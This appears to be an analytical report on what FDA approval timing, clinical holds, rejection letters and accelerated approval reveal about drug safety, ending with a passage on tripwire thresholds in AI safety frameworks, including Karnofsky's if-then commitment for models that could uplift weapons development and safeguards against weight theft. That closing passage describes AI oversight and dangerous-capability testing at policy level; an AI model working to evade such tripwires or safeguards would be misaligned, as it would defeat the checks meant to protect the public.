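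So an approval close to the deadline is a poor alarm, only slightly better than the loose alarm described earlier, which had a ratio of 1.6. Anyone who treated it as a warning would suspect almost six harmless drugs for each harmful one.

Even the figure of 2.1 is uncertain, because it is based on only 24 harmful drugs. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 3.2, which accounts for chance but not for mistakes in the data. If four of the 13 harmful near-deadline drugs belonged in the other group, the ratio would fall to about 1.5. The dispute over a handful of boxed warnings and approval dates therefore mattered to the main result.

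The two sides also seem to have understood the agency's timetable differently. In Carpenter's revised data, only 28% of drugs were approved near the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless they were counting different things.

### Difficult drugs or hasty reviews?

Even if the link is real, it could have two explanations. Reviewers may approve the straightforward drugs early, so the doubtful ones are still waiting when the deadline approaches. A long review would then reflect doubt, and outsiders would be right to treat it as a warning. Alternatively, the deadline rather than the evidence may determine when reviewers approve a drug, so they stop before they have finished and miss a danger or write a poor label.

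The explanations differ most in what they predict for drugs approved *after* the deadline. If difficulty is the cause, those drugs should be the riskiest, since they took longest to review. If haste is the cause, they should be safer than drugs approved just before the deadline, because the reviewers took the extra time they wanted. Both could be true, since the drugs still undecided near a deadline are probably harder than average to evaluate, and hurried reviewers are most likely to make mistakes on difficult cases.

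The 2008 figures can't separate the two, because "another time" covers both early and late approvals. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues separated early approvals from late ones, and reported that drugs approved just before the deadline had substantially different records after approval from drugs approved just after it and from those approved very early. If the drugs approved just before the deadline had more problems, as in the team's other studies, difficulty alone can't explain the difference.

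The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others in a set of 337 approved between 1993 and 2007. It used a larger set of controls, adjusting for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. The near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts. They were not significantly more likely to have some dosage forms discontinued by the company, which may or may not have been for safety reasons.

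These estimates are very imprecise, with standard errors implying 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 9 for boxed warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The team also matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, and they found no significant result in the opposite direction in any of their checks. But they could match only on what they had measured, and none of the controls captures how worried the reviewers were about a particular drug, which is the factor that the difficulty explanation depends on.

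Another check compared near-deadline approvals with drugs approved at the same point in the review before the Act existed. It supported the main result, but the difference it found could come from how difficult the drugs were to review rather than from the deadline. When reviews averaged more than two years, a drug approved in its tenth month had gone through unusually fast and may have been an easy case, whereas after the Act approval in the tenth month was ordinary.

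The best evidence for haste concerns the end of a review, when the FDA settles the label, which tells doctors who should not take the drug and what to watch for. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, some FDA staff said they had too little time to review and debate applications, and the inspectors worried that deadlines encouraged a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts. Near-deadline drugs seemed less likely to go before one than other drugs, but this result was significant in only one of two models.

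### The FDA economists' reply

In *Time Enough for Safety*, three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reanalysed the 2012 results. They said that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounders, factors that could affect both when a drug was approved and how safe it later proved to be. After cleaning the data and including plausible confounders, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant".

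Their objection is consistent with difficulty as the explanation, since a confounder might be whatever made certain drugs hard to review, but it is also consistent with no link at all. The original ranges were so wide that a few corrections could make a result insignificant.

Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors*, covered 219 drugs from an internal FDA database that companies submitted from November 1997 onwards and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 30 of them had received new boxed warnings and 11 had left the market for safety reasons. Neither the timing of approval within the review period nor the size of the clinical trials was significantly associated with either outcome.

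This null result deserves some weight. If near-deadline approval had the same likelihood ratio for boxed warnings as in the 2008 figures, a simple comparison with 30 such warnings would have had about an 80% chance of detecting the link. The chance would have been much lower with 11 withdrawals, so the result is weaker evidence about the most serious cases. The link may also be real but weaker than Carpenter's data suggested.

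Two other factors did predict new boxed warnings. Drugs that already had a boxed warning when approved were 3.88 times as likely to get a new one, often for an unrelated danger. Priority drugs were 3.51 times as likely to get one as standard drugs. Because priority drugs have a shorter review deadline, comparing review times across all drugs might make quick reviews look dangerous. The comparison makes sense only among drugs with the same deadline.

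*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, an older study by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the Act. This doesn't rule out harm from haste, because the Act imposed deadlines but also introduced fees that paid for more reviewers. Better reviews of most drugs could have offset worse reviews of the hurried ones.

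These studies are not fully independent of one another because they share authors. Nardinelli, an economist at the agency being studied, was an author of all three studies that found no link, and Carpenter was an author of all those that found one, so work by other teams is especially useful.

### Evidence from other teams

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, including 39 biologics (drugs made from living cells or organisms). Their measure of harm was broader than the one Carpenter's team used because it included FDA safety communications as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals, and it counted every event, even when one drug had several. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had a total of 123 events, only three of which were withdrawals.

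Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.90 times the event rate of other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had 0.46 times the rate of the rest (0.24 to 0.87). Downing and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, including accelerated approval, which was also associated with more events. They advised interpreting the findings cautiously.

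Difficulty would explain both results, because reviewers would quickly approve the drugs they had least reason to doubt. Haste explains the higher rate of problems near the deadline, but not why shorter reviews went with fewer problems. But difficulty does not easily explain why near-deadline drugs would do worse than later ones, and Downing's comparison group, like Carpenter's, mixes early approvals with late ones. The study therefore supports a link between timing and safety but does not establish its cause.

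The two effects can also offset each other. A priority drug approved just inside its six-month deadline would count both as a near-deadline approval and as a review of under 200 days. Multiplying the two estimates gives 0.87, close to no effect, so the approval date would hardly change an outsider's view of such a drug.

The most recent study more clearly supports difficulty as the explanation. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019, with follow-up to the end of 2024. The FDA took safety action on 130 of them. Among the 260 approved after October 2013, the time to first action for drugs reviewed for more than 400 days was about a sixth as long as for other drugs (a ratio of 0.16, with a range of 0.03 to 0.73).

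A standard review that ends on the current deadline lasts about 365 days, so a review of more than 400 days has missed it. A rush to meet the deadline can't easily explain why drugs with such long reviews soon had problems. More likely, the reviews took so long because something about the drugs was hard to resolve.

Alternatively, the FDA may watch doubtful drugs more closely and so find their problems sooner. Drugs for which it had required further safety studies at approval also had safety actions sooner than other drugs, in about a third of the time. This could be because the agency had correctly identified the riskier drugs, or because it had merely looked harder at them. In either case, a very long review reflected something about the drug.

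The same study gives a reason not to treat a fast review as a sign of safety. Among the recent approvals, drugs with "breakthrough therapy" status, which the FDA grants to speed up especially promising treatments, had their first safety action in about a tenth of the time it took for the others. As with priority review, the FDA had sped up these drugs because of the benefit it expected, not because it had found few safety concerns.

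### The December surge

A different approach is to look at calendar deadlines, which have nothing to do with the drug. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American applications approved between 1980 and 2016, and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. If approvals were spread evenly, about 8% would fall in December, but 15% did in the United States and 21% did elsewhere.

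Approvals also surged at the end of each month, though by less. In the week before Thanksgiving, they rose in the United States but not in other countries, and in the week before Lunar New Year they rose in Asia but not in America or Europe. No formal rule explains this pattern, since review clocks differ in length between countries and the FDA reports its annual output for a year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think regulators were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

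Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. In the United States, the pattern was similar for month-end approvals and for deaths and other serious effects. Reports per December drug were also about 10% higher when December's share of the year's American approvals was nine percentage points (one standard deviation) higher.

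These reports have well-known weaknesses. Doctors and companies fail to report many adverse effects, a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm, and widely used drugs generate more reports than rarely used ones. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for market size in the American data, and the results held.

Their main advantage is that December doesn't make a drug harder to review. They still had to consider whether regulators leave their hardest cases until the end of the year. They found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others in their chemistry or biological target, and had not spent unusually long under review. This is better evidence for haste than any of the studies of official review deadlines.

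They also checked whether companies were timing weak applications to land in the December rush, by working out when each American application would have come due if the FDA had kept to its schedule. Drugs due in December were no more harmful than others, which makes strategic timing unlikely. But if reviewers were hurrying in December, the drugs due that month should have been more harmful too. The extra harm seems to have come from drugs that were approved in December but due at some other time. Haste is still the natural explanation if reviewers approved those drugs early to clear their desks. If the drugs were overdue, the explanation might be that they were difficult to review. Drugs approved in December had not waited longer than usual, which favours haste but isn't conclusive.

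Cohen and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the deaths involved. American and European regulators approve about 77 drugs each December, and a drug approved at another time of year has about 1,200 adverse-effect reports. An extra 20% comes to about 18,500 reports. In the American data 7.6% of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. Under other assumptions the figure rises to 9,000. These estimates count each extra report of a death as a death caused by the rush, and they leave out the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that if regulators are normally too cautious, a laxer December might do more good than harm, but they see no reason why the right standard should depend on the date.

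Haste alone also doesn't explain why regulators under pressure approve drugs, since a refusal would meet the deadline too. Cohen and colleagues suggest that approvals are easier to present as achievements. A refusal brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients, while the harm from a bad approval usually takes years to appear. Downing and colleagues found a median of 4.2 years between approval and the first safety event.

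### Re-reviewing hurried approvals

Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to smooth approvals over the year, for example by capping each month's total at twice the average of the previous 11 months. The other is a "holding tank" for drugs approved at the end of a year or month, or just before a long holiday. These drugs would not go on sale at once, and regulators would look at them again after the date had passed, for example in early January.

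The holding tank would delay drugs because of their approval date, which is weak evidence of danger, and it would delay many of them. Cohen and colleagues measured a surge in American approvals in the last ten days of each month, when approvals are about 45% higher than in either of the two earlier parts of the month. If "month-end" meant those ten days, the tank would hold around 42% of approvals, and adding the rest of December would bring the total to about half. A narrower rule would delay fewer drugs, but regulators might respond by clearing pending applications a few days earlier.

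The second look would help if a tired reviewer had overlooked a drug interaction or approved too high a dose, because a colleague could easily correct the label in January. But Schick, Miller and colleagues concluded that the later safety problems in their data were generally not visible in the evidence available at approval. If that is right, a second reading of the same file would mostly confirm the first, and the danger would emerge only with more patients and more time. Regulators could test this fairly cheaply by re-reviewing a random sample of December and mid-year approvals and checking whether they changed the December labels more often.

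The FDA's proposal for 2028 to 2032, published in August 2026, keeps the 10-month and six-month review goals, HMP Global Learning Network reported. To address haste, the agency would instead commit to sending companies its comments on the label one to two months before the deadline, which would move some of the work out of the final weeks. Congress has to renew the user fees by the end of September 2027. According to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*, a senior official said in November that the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal.

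The proposal would also let the FDA extend the deadline once, at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). This could relieve the pressure on reviewers who need a little longer and would otherwise have to choose between a hurried approval, a refusal and a missed goal. It could also make delays more informative. If the FDA extended a review only for an unresolved safety question, and gave that as the reason, an extension would be a triggered delay and outsiders could reasonably worry about the drug. They would learn much less if the FDA also used extensions for late paperwork or a backlog of factory inspections.

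## Clinical holds, rejection letters and accelerated approval

A drug's approval date doesn't show why approval took as long as it did, but the FDA gives reasons for some delays. It can stop a trial with a clinical hold, or refuse an application with a letter listing the application's faults. Outsiders can usually learn more from those reasons than from the length of the delay, if they get to see them. Accelerated approval instead lets a drug go on sale before part of the evidence has been collected.

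### How a clinical hold works

A company that wants to test a new drug on people first sends the FDA its animal data and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines a hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way. A hold may cover every trial of the drug or only some.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the FDA may stop an early trial if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure describing the drug to them is misleading, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk. It may stop a later trial for any of these reasons, or because the design plainly cannot answer the question the trial is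 meant to settle.

Before issuing a hold, the FDA must try to settle the matter with the company. In guidance, the FDA reported that these talks resolve most potential holds, particularly those over poor monitoring of patients. If the talks fail, the agency orders the hold, sometimes by telephone, and must send the company a written explanation within 30 days. During a hold, nobody in a proposed trial may receive the drug. Investigators in a trial already under way must stop recruiting and should take existing participants off the drug, unless the FDA lets those participants continue for their own safety.

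To get the hold lifted, the company has to answer every point the FDA raised. The FDA then has 30 days to reply in writing, and the trial can't restart until the FDA agrees. If all of a drug's trials stay on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive.

A hold is a triggered delay, and the talks beforehand should make it a stronger sign of a serious problem. Suppose reviewers have 100 concerns about trials, 30 of them serious. If talks resolve 60 of the 70 minor concerns but only five of the serious ones, 35 holds remain, and 25 of them (71%) reflect a serious problem. Without the talks, all 100 concerns would lead to holds, and 30% of those would reflect a serious problem.

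Still, a hold may be evidence of a serious problem with the doctor running the trial rather than with the drug. Under FDA's *Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct*, the agency may stop a trial because the doctor broke the rules, and may also stop that doctor's trials of other drugs. These holds are meant to protect participants while slower enforcement proceeds. A hold for missing information is evidence mainly about the company's paperwork, though the company might have left out a study because it expected bad results. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of hold they are seeing, because the FDA generally treats applications to run trials as confidential and leaves the company to announce any hold.

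### Why the FDA refuses drugs

If a drug gets through its trials, the company applies to sell it. If the FDA refuses, it sends a complete response letter, which describes the specific deficiencies reviewers found and may recommend fixes, according to FDA's *Complete Response Letters*. The company can resubmit, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. A resubmission starts a new review period of two months for small corrections and six for larger ones.

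*Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examines FDA letters and reviews for 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them at the first attempt and refused the other 151. By June 2013 it had approved 71 of the refused drugs, a median of 435 days after the first refusal. The table breaks the refusals down by reason.

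| Problem that prevented approval | Drugs refused | Later approved | Share later approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness only | 48 | 15 | 31% |
| Safety only | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| Both | 41 | 13 | 32% |
| Neither (manufacturing or labelling) | 23 | 19 | 83% |
| All refusals | 151 | 71 | 47% |

The FDA had safety concerns in 80 of the 151 refusals (53%), so inferring them from a refusal alone would have been wrong almost half the time.

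A safety concern could be either evidence of harm or a gap in the evidence. Many of these drugs had been linked in trials to strokes, heart attacks, liver damage or other serious events. For others, the company had tested too few patients, left out a standard study, or failed to follow up a warning sign from animal experiments. Sacks and colleagues also counted uncertainty about the right dose as both a safety and an effectiveness problem, which applied to 24 drugs, more than half of those in the "both" row.

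Safety concerns barely helped predict whether a refused drug would eventually reach the market. They appeared in 54% of refusals of drugs that never won approval and 52% of refusals of drugs that eventually did, a likelihood ratio of 1.03. Effectiveness concerns appeared in 76% and 39%, a ratio of 1.9. This is probably because, as Sacks and colleagues also say, a company can often manage a danger with a label warning or a monitoring programme, but neither will make a weak drug work. Some dangers could not be managed this way, however. In trials of 11 of the refused drugs, death rates were higher with the drug than with the comparator, and the FDA approved none of the 11 during the study.

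The categories come from FDA staff, who classified their own agency's decisions by consensus. They left out biologics and counted manufacturing problems only when safety and effectiveness were satisfactory, so more than 23 drugs may have had such problems. More importantly, nobody knows how many of the refusals were false alarms, because companies couldn't sell the drugs and there is no record of what would have happened to patients if they had taken them.

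A refusal is also more surprising for some types of drug than for others. The FDA refused 28% of cancer drugs at the first attempt, compared with 69% of lung and allergy drugs. It refused 32% of drugs with priority review and 60% of the rest.

### What companies told the public

For most of this period, outsiders who wanted to know why the FDA had refused a drug had to rely on the company's account. The FDA's Peter Lurie and colleagues could check how reliable those accounts were because they had access to the confidential letters. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015) covers all 61 applications that the agency's drug centre first refused between August 2008 and June 2013, 48 for conventional drugs and 13 for biologics (Karst and Torrente, 2015, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*). Lurie's team split each letter into separate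 statements, sorted them into seven subject areas, and looked for matching statements in the company's press release. They searched company websites and the internet for the releases (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015).

The FDA study found no press release for 11 of the letters (18%). Another 13 letters had press releases that matched nothing in the letter, a count calculated from percentages in BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015). So for 24 of the 61 refusals (39%), the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from the company.

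Pharmacy Times (2025) gives the more detailed results:

| What the FDA had written | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about effectiveness | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher death rates in treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

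The 14% figure makes companies look somewhat worse than they were, because it counts minor and serious points equally, and a reasonable press release would leave out most of the minor ones. The last two rows avoid this problem. A new trial can take years and be very expensive, so investors would want to know about it, and companies disclosed the need for one more often than not. But they disclosed only one of the seven findings of higher mortality.

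Seven of the 61 letters (11.5%) reported higher mortality. In the 60 cases where the company didn't mention such a finding, six of the letters (10%) contained one, so a press release that didn't mention deaths was hardly any comfort. Grossman's argument that buyers should assume the worst from silence doesn't work here, because drug investors knew that the company had a letter but not whether it contained anything about deaths, and most letters didn't.

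Companies disclose even less about an earlier kind of refusal. If an application is too incomplete to review, the FDA can refuse to file it, usually within 60 days. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) examined 103 of these letters and classed 84.5% of the 644 reasons for refusal as scientific deficiencies. Applicants had publicly disclosed only 16 of the letters and 35 of the reasons (5%).

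### Publication of the letters since 2025

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing refusal letters, but the agency did not do it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* recounts that Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner who favoured the idea, said afterwards that the obstacle was the staff time needed to remove confidential details.

In July 2025, under Commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024 into a public database. Eglovitch (2025) reports in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that the agency had already published most of them in its approval files, and that all of them concerned products it later approved. The release was therefore less of a change than it seemed, and it might have misled a reader into concluding that refused drugs always get approved in the end. In the study by Sacks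 and colleagues, fewer than half of the refused drugs were eventually approved.

The FDA took the more important step that September, when it released 89 more letters and promised to publish new ones promptly, including those for drugs it had not approved. Outsiders could now read the agency's objections to a drug while it was still off the market. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Makes Good on Promise to Publish CRLs for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) found that the FDA had mostly left its criticisms of clinical trials readable but had blacked out the names of factories that failed inspection.

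The policy soon affected what companies disclosed, since a company gains little by leaving out bad news that the FDA is about to publish. When the FDA declined to approve Disc Medicine's drug bitopertin in February 2026, the company published the rejection letter with its own announcement. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* contrasts this with how biotech companies usually behaved before.

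Other companies objected. Capricor complained that the FDA had published its rejection letter without warning and had misread its data, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. A published letter gives only the agency's side. On 20 April 2026, a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to give applicants notice and a chance to respond before publication, as FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update* (2026) explains. The FDA had also long maintained that it would need to change its regulations before publishing the letters, because a letter reveals that an application exists, and the consumer group CSPI (2026) judged the legal basis for publication unclear.

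The FDA stopped publishing rejection letters in April, confirmed in early July that it had paused, and posted 14 letters on 10 July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026). BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) put the number at 16. By 13 August the database held 458 letters, according to Laurent's *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (2026). The agency was also planning a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*.

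On 2 October, FDA restated its commitment to transparency in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), citing Lurie's finding that companies had left out 85% of the agency's safety and effectiveness concerns. Six weeks later, the agency appeared to have stopped disclosing complete response letters again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

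Publishing rejection letters irregularly loses much of the benefit. If the FDA published every letter within, say, a week, an outsider who found none could be sure that the agency hadn't refused the drug, and companies would have no reason to be vague. If publication stops and starts, a missing letter could mean that the decision is still pending, that the FDA refused the drug during a pause in publication, or that the office that redacts trade secrets has a backlog.

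### When the problem is the factory

One of the drugs refused in April was GTx-104, an injectable form of nimodipine that Grace Therapeutics had developed for a type of bleeding around the brain. The FDA cited deficiencies in manufacturing and laboratory studies rather than concerns about safety or effectiveness, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'complete response letter'*. The agency sent the rejection letter on 23 April and published it on 10 July. During those 11 weeks, outsiders had only the company's account of the refusal, and could not tell from the date alone that it was different from a refusal over patient deaths.

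In an older, simpler case, the FDA refused in 2010 to approve Ofirmev, an injectable form of the painkiller acetaminophen, because of problems at a factory in Mississippi, as BioSpace's *FDA Publishes Cache of Complete Response Letters in Bid for ‘Radical Transparency’* notes. The agency approved the product that November. Doctors already had decades of experience with acetaminophen, including its dangers to the liver, and the refusal gave them no reason to change their view of it.

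Factory defects can hurt people. The manufacturing problems Sacks and colleagues found included high levels of endotoxin, a bacterial poison. But the danger comes from how a particular plant makes the product, so the company can remove it by repairing the plant or using another one. That is presumably why 83% of the drugs in the manufacturing and labelling row eventually won approval.

A refusal over factory problems may be more informative about other drugs made at the same site than about the drug refused. An outsider who knew which plant had failed could ask what else it produced, but the FDA removes factory names from the letters.

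Some of these refusals also result from the review deadline. Citeline's *Complete Response Letters* reported that, according to Melissa Mendoza, who directs the compliance office at the FDA's biologics centre, a factory that isn't ready for inspection leaves little time to fix any defects before the deadline. The agency may then refuse an application over a defect that could have been fixed in a few more weeks. Outsiders who don't know the reason for a delay, as with the US government's unexplained holds on AI models in 2026, can't identify and exclude such cases.

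### Early approval on a surrogate

Bitopertin, the drug whose refusal letter Disc published, treats a rare disease that makes sunlight painful. The FDA had given it a voucher for an especially quick review. According to Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency*, Disc relied on a biomarker, a substance measured in the blood, as evidence, and the agency refused the drug because the company hadn't shown that changes in the biomarker were associated with any benefit to patients.

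If the FDA had accepted the biomarker, it could have used accelerated approval. It created this route in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company may sell such a drug based on its effect on a surrogate, a measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For example, a shrinking tumour may predict longer survival. The company must usually run a confirmatory trial to show whether the benefit is real. The FDA grants full approval if the trial succeeds and can withdraw the drug if it fails.

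Patients with no good treatment may gain years of access through accelerated approval. They also take on more of the uncertainty, which is consistent with the higher rate of safety events in Downing's study.

Confirmatory trials often run late. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished trials, and that 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date.

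### Is a late confirmatory trial a warning?

A company loses sales when it holds a product back, but when a confirmatory trial is late, it keeps selling the drug until the results arrive. A company that expects the trial to succeed still has some reason to hurry, since full approval would reassure doctors and insurers. One that expects failure profits from every extra month, so late trials should be more common among drugs that don't work.

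Trials of good drugs can also run late. Once a drug is on sale, few patients will join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and rare diseases have few patients to begin with. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. Its confirmatory trial had started in 2009 but took until 2018 to finish, partly because American doctors were already prescribing the drug, and most of the women who took part lived outside the United States. Although the delay had an innocent explanation, the drug turned out not to work.

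Suppose that one in five drugs with accelerated approval has no benefit, and that confirmatory trials run late for 60% of these drugs and 30% of the others. A late trial then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that a drug has no benefit from 20% to 33%. This is a reason for doctors to check how strong the original evidence was, but hardly a reason to stop prescribing the drug. A late trial is evidence of a lack of benefit more than of danger, though patients taking a useless drug risk side effects for no benefit.

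Until recently, the FDA could do little when confirmatory trials ran late or failed. In August 2010 it proposed withdrawing midodrine, a blood pressure drug on sale since 1996, because companies had never confirmed its benefit. Patients and doctors protested, and the drug stayed on the market. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, after its confirmatory trial had failed, but the company contested the proposal and the drug remained on sale until April 2023.

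Congress gave the FDA more power over accelerated approvals in December 2022, through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. By the time of approval, it must set the trial's conditions, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report their progress every 180 days, and they break the law if they fail to pursue the trial with due diligence. The Act also created a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval. The company gets an explanation, a chance to appeal in writing and a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, but no longer gets the full hearing that had helped keep Makena on sale.

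The change was mainly meant to get results sooner, but it should also make a late trial stronger evidence that the drug doesn't work. If a trial has recruited most of its patients before the drug goes on sale, slow recruitment, the most common innocent explanation for a delay, no longer applies. Suppose that trials then run late for only 10% of drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. Late trials would be rarer, the likelihood ratio would rise from 2 to 3, and the chance that a drug with a late trial doesn't work would rise to 43%.

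### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The therapy uses a virus to deliver a gene for a shortened version of dystrophin, the muscle protein that these patients lack. A single dose costs about $3.2 million. On 22 June 2023 the FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could still walk, using the amount of the shortened protein in their muscles as the surrogate endpoint.

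The confirmatory trial was on time. It was fully enrolled at the time of approval, and the manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, announced the results on 30 October 2023. After a year, treated boys had gained 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on placebo had gained 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the trial missed its main goal. But some secondary measures looked better, and on 20 June 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's biologics centre, overruled the agency's reviewers and extended the approval. The treatment received full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk and accelerated approval, pending another confirmatory trial, for those who couldn't.

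Sarepta announced in March 2025 that a 16-year-old boy had died of acute liver failure after treatment, and on 15 June it announced a second such death. Neither boy could walk. The company stopped supplying the treatment to patients who couldn't walk but continued supplying it to others.

A third patient was then reported to have died of liver failure, a 51-year-old man in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. On 18 July the FDA put Sarepta's trials for the man's disease, limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, on clinical hold and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Elevidys was already on sale and a hold applies only to trials, so the agency began with a request. Sarepta refused, but agreed three days later.

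| Date in 2025 | Patients who could walk | Patients who couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | Sarepta keeps supplying | Sarepta stops supplying |
| 22 July | Sarepta pauses at the FDA's request | Still stopped |
| 28 July | The FDA recommends lifting the pause | Still stopped |
| 14 November | Still approved, with a boxed warning | The FDA removes them from the label |

Sarepta's decision in June was fairly good evidence of danger because the company gave up sales it badly wanted. But after two deaths it also faced lawsuits and a possible ban, so it may have acted partly to save the rest of the market. Its refusal in July is harder to interpret. Sarepta may have had good reason to think the drug was safer for younger boys who could walk, since they generally weigh less and so receive a smaller total dose of virus. But patients who could walk were also its only remaining customers, so it had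 a financial reason to refuse.

The FDA's July request covered patients for whom the evidence of danger was much weaker. On 25 July the agency said it was investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys. If the treatment had killed him, his death would have been the first sign that boys like him were at similar risk. Three days later the FDA concluded the death was unrelated and cleared shipments to patients who could walk.

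Families and politicians had been pressing the FDA to end the pause, and Vinay Prasad, who had succeeded Marks, left the agency the day after the reversal (he was back within two weeks). Pressure and evidence both favored ending the pause, so an outsider couldn't tell how much each had contributed. That made the decision less reassuring than a clean test result.

The November label was better evidence because the agency had had months to examine the cases by then, and it treated the two groups differently. The agency also required Sarepta to study liver injury in about 200 more patients.

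## Tripwire thresholds in AI safety frameworks

The FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys after patients had died. AI developers intend the tripwires in their safety frameworks to work earlier, before anyone has used a dangerous model to do harm.

### Karnofsky's design

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through one such commitment in detail, for a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and hardly any of them want to misuse it. A model that could advise anyone would remove this protection. Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage.

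The tripwire is a model's ability to give a malicious person without specialist knowledge a substantial chance of producing a chemical or biological weapon, which Karnofsky suggests could mean more than 10%. The ideal test would give some novices the model and others only search engines and textbooks, then compare how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run that test, because a success would be a real weapon, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, which is slow and expensive. They can have a human expert advise novices over chat, note where the advice helped most, and check whether a model's answers are as good at those points. Or they can ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which was the usual method in 2024.

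If a model has the capability, the developer must put two safeguards in place. The first must reliably stop even determined users from getting the advice out of the model. The second must make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse.

A developer that can't provide both safeguards must not release or even store the model until it can. Because the rule covers storage, the developer will probably have to pause further training when early warnings appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

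Under a tripwire threshold, a release is delayed only if the model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards aren't ready. Suppose 100 models out of 1,000 have the capability, a perfect test finds them all, and developers have safeguards ready for 80 of them. The other 20 are delayed. An outsider who hears of a delay can be sure the model has the capability. But 80 of the 980 models released on time (8%) have it too, so an on-time release is reassuring only if the safeguards work.

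Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary promises alone to keep risks low. In the paper's example timeline, companies experiment for a year or two, outside audits and industry standards follow, and regulation becomes practical perhaps as early as 2026.

### What OpenAI and Google have promised

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' policies. Eight of them, including OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, contained conditions for halting development. Those two companies' current rules differ considerably.

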